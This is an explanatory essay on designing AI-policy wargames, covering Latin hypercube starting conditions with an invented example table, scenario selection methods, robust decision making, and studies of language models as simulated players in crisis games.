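The organisers divide each variable's distribution into six equally likely bands. They start one run in the middle of each band, near the 8th, 25th, 42nd, 58th, 75th and 92nd percentiles. They shuffle the bands separately for each variable, so a run with a high value on one variable may have a low value on another. Statisticians call this Latin hypercube sampling. The table uses invented answers about the end of 2027, with percentiles in brackets.

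| Run | Longest task AI completes half the time | Downloadable models trail by | Government learns of the incident after | Voters naming AI as top problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 working week (8th) | 6 months (42nd) | 20 days (42nd) | 0.5% (8th) |
| 2 | 3 weeks (25th) | 18 months (92nd) | 90 days (75th) | 8% (75th) |
| 3 | 5 weeks (42nd) | 4 months (25th) | 1 day (8th) | 20% (92nd) |
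| 4 | 8 weeks (58th) | 2 months (8th) | 250 days (92nd) | 4% (58th) |
| 5 | 14 weeks (75th) | 11 months (75th) | 7 days (25th) | 1% (25th) |
| 6 | 40 weeks (92nd) | 8 months (58th) | 45 days (58th) | 2% (42nd) |

If all six runs used the same script, they would differ only in what the players did. If that script opened with an obvious attack, the unit would never face a breach that had stayed hidden for months, as it does in runs 2 and 4. To play run 4, the facilitator can let the company and the attackers move first while the government players argue about a budget, then give the government players an eight-month-old trail of evidence.

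Evenly spaced starts also cover the range better than randomly drawn ones. Six random starts would leave about two of the six bands empty on each variable. If the panel's distribution is right, they would bracket the outcome of a given variable 71% of the time, compared with 83% for evenly spaced starts.

Three facilitators could take two runs each, one with runs 1 and 6, another with 2 and 5, and the third with 3 and 4, so that each handles a slower and a faster start. Otherwise one facilitator might get all the fast runs and make fast progress look more dangerous than it is. The organisers should also mix the groups, so that the officials don't all play slow futures and the AI researchers fast ones.

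Even with this design, at least one of the four variables will fall beyond the outermost starting values 52% of the time, assuming the variables are independent and the panel is calibrated. If the panel's ranges are 1.6 times too narrow, the figure rises to 86%. If a panel has a record of giving ranges that are too narrow, the organisers should therefore widen them before choosing the starting values. Players' choices can take a run beyond its starting values, but organisers should not rely on this.

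The table includes six of the 1,296 possible combinations of four variables with six bands each, and none of the six has every variable near its upper end. If the panel thinks fast AI progress would alarm voters, the organisers should put the high bands for progress and voter concern in the same runs, perhaps leaving one run, like run 6, in which AI progresses quickly and few voters care. The runs will include a war or a change of government only if the outsider from step 4 thinks of it.

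Six runs are also a poor way to identify causes. If the unit fails in runs 2 and 4, which have the two longest delays, delay may not be the cause. Of the 15 possible pairs of runs, eight have the two highest or the two lowest values of some variable, so two unrelated failures would appear to share a cause more often than not. To test whether delay matters, the organisers should replay run 4 with the delay cut to one day and everything else unchanged, preferably more than once.

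### Which steps have direct evidence

| Step | Evidence | What remains inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better private questions | Experiments with quizzes and forecasts | That they work as well for AI panels |
| A place for unlisted outcomes | Experiments showing that people neglect omitted causes | That an outsider or a reserved share fixes this |
| Varied starting conditions | Arithmetic, if the elicited ranges are sound | That players' expectations widen |
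| Varied facilitators and players | A small difference between AI judges | How much the results of human games would change |
| Stated odds | 378 actions re-judged by AI | That human rulings become steadier |
| Questions after play | Experts' judgements moved towards the scenario they had discussed | That pooling the groups removes the pull |
| Scored ranges | Proof that honest percentiles get the best expected score | That panels learn from the scores |

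The last inference is doubtful, since finance chiefs barely improved despite years of feedback from the stock market. Publishing scores still helps readers judge how far to trust the next set of ranges. An organiser who can make only two changes should probably ask better questions before the game and vary the starting conditions. Both take few resources, and without them the other steps would have only a narrow range of outcomes to draw on.

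### Choosing the most different scenarios

An organiser could use a program to choose starting scenarios that are as far apart as possible, instead of spreading them evenly. The program gives each candidate scenario a position on every variable, measures the distances between candidates and keeps the set whose two closest members are furthest apart.

With a few runs and many variables, this mostly selects corners, where every variable is very high or very low. Those scenarios are useful for finding out what breaks a plan, but they give a poor picture of what is likely. If the four variables above are independent, the chance that all four outcomes fall in a top or bottom band is about 1.2%. The selection also depends on which variables the designers measure, because a program can't spread scenarios along a variable they left out.

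Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues list this among several formal techniques in *Energy scenario choices*, and add that it is often unclear what kind of scenario set is adequate. They reviewed twelve British energy exercises from 1978 to 2002 and found that the choice of scenarios followed the debates of the day. The first, a government paper written after the oil crisis, contained a single forecast and claimed that it covered "a wide range of possible futures". Environmental groups responded with scenarios of low energy use. Trutnevyte and colleagues recommend using several organisations and several methods, and paying more attention to structural changes, such as changes in who governs the energy system. For AI, a comparable change would be governments taking over the leading companies, which scenarios that vary only test scores would not capture.

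Choosing scenarios by judgement can unintentionally bias the set. The Centre for Future Generations started its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no variables, which make 512 combinations. It removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines, without assigning likelihoods. Two of its rules excluded futures in which AI had not sped up AI research at least threefold and either alignment was unsolved (there was no reliable way to make AI share its developers' goals) or the United States and China were in an escalating race. Taken literally, these rules remove 192 of the 256 combinations without such a speed-up and none of the 256 with it.

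The final set still included a slow scenario, but the designers had far fewer slow variants to draw on. Late 2026 fits one of the excluded combinations, because AI is estimated to speed up AI research about 1.7-fold and alignment is unsolved. The centre had dropped that combination because it thought alignment mattered less there, not because it considered the combination unlikely. Choosing futures this way is reasonable for a policy discussion, but it is a good reason not to treat the chosen scenarios as the range of possible outcomes.

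### Testing a plan on thousands of futures

Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails, which Lempert (2020) describes as running the analysis backwards. Analysts build a computer model of how the plan's results depend on uncertain conditions, then run it thousands or millions of times with different values for those conditions. An algorithm looks for the conditions that best separate success from failure. Those conditions become the scenarios, and the analysts revise the plan and test it again. One study Lempert presents tested a Sacramento-region transport plan that had to improve mobility while cutting greenhouse gases.

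For the incident unit, a very simple model might be

cases per month = AI agents in use × serious incidents per agent × share reported

Suppose the unit can handle 60 cases a month. With 20 million agents, five serious incidents a month per million agents and 35% of incidents reported, it gets 35 cases a month. If another part of the government's policy, a new reporting law, succeeds in doubling the share reported to 70%, the unit gets 70 cases and the plan fails because it can't keep up. An analyst who varied all three inputs would find this quickly, but a panel asked to describe a bad future would probably start by assuming more incidents.

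Planners can test a plan against many possible futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is, which is a great advantage with AI. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* applied this approach to near-term pollution control, grouping the futures in which a strategy was vulnerable and turning each group into a story. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using it for AI policy, with thousands of scenarios instead of the one to three most likely.

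However, the computer varies only what the model contains, so thousands of futures may share one mistake, as the old forecasts of American energy use did. People also eventually have to decide whether a failure is likely enough to be worth preventing, which means judging probabilities after all. The method works well for generating the starting conditions of a game, in which players can add the bargaining, panic and deceit that the model leaves out.

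### Working back from an extreme outcome

An organiser can also give a group an outcome and ask how it came about. "It is December 2028, and the government has closed the incident unit after a scandal" is a more productive prompt than "What could go wrong?" because the group can't dismiss the outcome and has to look for causes.

A group that finds one good story may come to believe it. Adding causes to the description of an event can make the event seem more probable, as Tversky and Kahneman found with forecasters in Istanbul. The organiser should therefore ask for several routes to the same ending that share no important step, and have other people judge how probable the ending is. If four independent routes each have a 3% chance, the ending has an 11% chance. A group that found only one of them would put the ending at 3%, or much higher if the story was vivid.

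The method helps fill in a list of outcomes, and one of the six runs could start halfway along a route nobody had considered. It can't produce the range of outcomes, because someone chose the ending.

### Language models as players

With automated players, an exercise could be run thousands of times instead of six. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe Snow Globe, a program in which language models can play every role and adjudicate. It finishes an AI-incident exercise in under a minute, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes. Hogan and Brennen also simulated a crisis between two invented countries, running each version 20 times. War broke out once when both leaders were instructed to avoid it at all costs, four times when one leader had permission to start a war, and 14 times when both did.

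Much of the variety therefore came from the instructions. Copies of one model, given the same instructions, tend to act alike even when the task is to differ. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked people and 16 language models for open-ended answers, such as the name of a city, and rewarded them for answering differently from another player of the same kind. Two copies of a model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. Random picks from a list of about four answers would match as often as the models did, and picks from a list of about 25 would match as often as people did. Pairing different models, giving them personas and raising the randomness of their output all made matches less common, but people were still better at diverging.

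Other games have produced similar results. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method (2025)* describes one in which players choose a number from 11 to 20 and get a bonus for being exactly one below their opponent. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary (2025)* calls this acting as an "average persona". Better models may not solve the problem. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games (2026)* reviews a strand of research that finds models become more deterministic as they become more capable.

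A lack of variety can remove a whole class of endings. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 nuclear crises against one another, choosing from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in roughly 650 decisions. Deadlines mattered too. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, but in games with one it escalated much further and won three-quarters of the time. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

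League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got nearly the opposite result at first. Their AI players wrote their own moves, set their own goals and avoided war. But when one side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its terms, the conflict escalated to nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell whether the goal, the menu of moves or the model makes the difference. They say running one model a thousand times can give a precise but wrong answer, like repeatedly weighing a steak with a butcher's thumb on the scale.

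Comparisons with human players are discouraging for the use of language models in long games. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students in four crisis simulations. The models picked the students' action 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Random choice among the three to six options for each decision would match 17–33% of the time, so by the second round the models matched the students about as often as guessing would. Some of the gap may be ordinary variation between groups of students, but the comparison can't show how much. In an earlier game, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found that simulated and expert human players agreed on about half of 21 possible actions.

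Automated games are most useful for rehearsal. Before inviting officials, organisers can play each of the six starts a hundred times, with several companies' models and different goals and deadlines, and look for rules that always produce the same ending. They should not report the share of automated runs that end in war or a treaty as a probability unless someone has checked such shares against real events. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs (2026)* offers a method organisers could use for this check. Its testbed, PolicyCast, covers 1,260 AI policies, gives models only evidence dated before each decision, and scores their forecasts of whether the policy passed and whom it affected.

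### Objections to wide ranges

Shell's managers could not use the planners' first wide set of scenarios, so the fear that wide ranges paralyse decision-makers has some basis. It doesn't help a minister much to learn only that an incident may stay hidden for between one and 250 days. The organisers should also report the point in the range at which the decision changes. If the unit copes in all six runs, the width of the range doesn't matter for that decision. If it fails whenever delays exceed two months, ministers can discuss a law that makes companies report sooner. They can also fund a small unit now and agree on what would trigger an expansion. Sometimes a wide range shows that no affordable plan works in every case, and officials then have to accept a risk that a narrower range would have hidden.

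The objection that extreme scenarios damage an exercise's credibility is harder to answer, because an official who finds one scenario absurd may ignore the other five. Taking the extremes from the participants' own answers should help, because the organisers can then truthfully say that the group gave a one-in-six chance to the range each extreme starting scenario represents. If the organisers have widened the ranges, they should show the past forecasting errors that justify doing so. No experiment has tested whether this persuades officials, and it won't always. In 2022, for example, most superforecasters would have thought it far-fetched for a game to open with AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

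Each participant needs to attend only one of the six runs, which suits senior officials who may have only half a day. In that time, they can answer questions for 20 minutes, play for two hours, answer the questions again and attend a debrief. At RAND's usual 10 to 16 people per session, six runs need 60 to 96 participants. RAND found 119 for its pandemic exercise, though a small country might struggle to find enough.

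If there is only one group, the organisers could instead run three short openings, starting near the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles of the panel's forecasts, and ask for one decision in each. If the panel were calibrated, the actual value of a given variable would fall between the lowest and highest starting points two-thirds of the time. If the officials have time for only one opening, the game serves as training, and any estimates have to come from the questionnaires.
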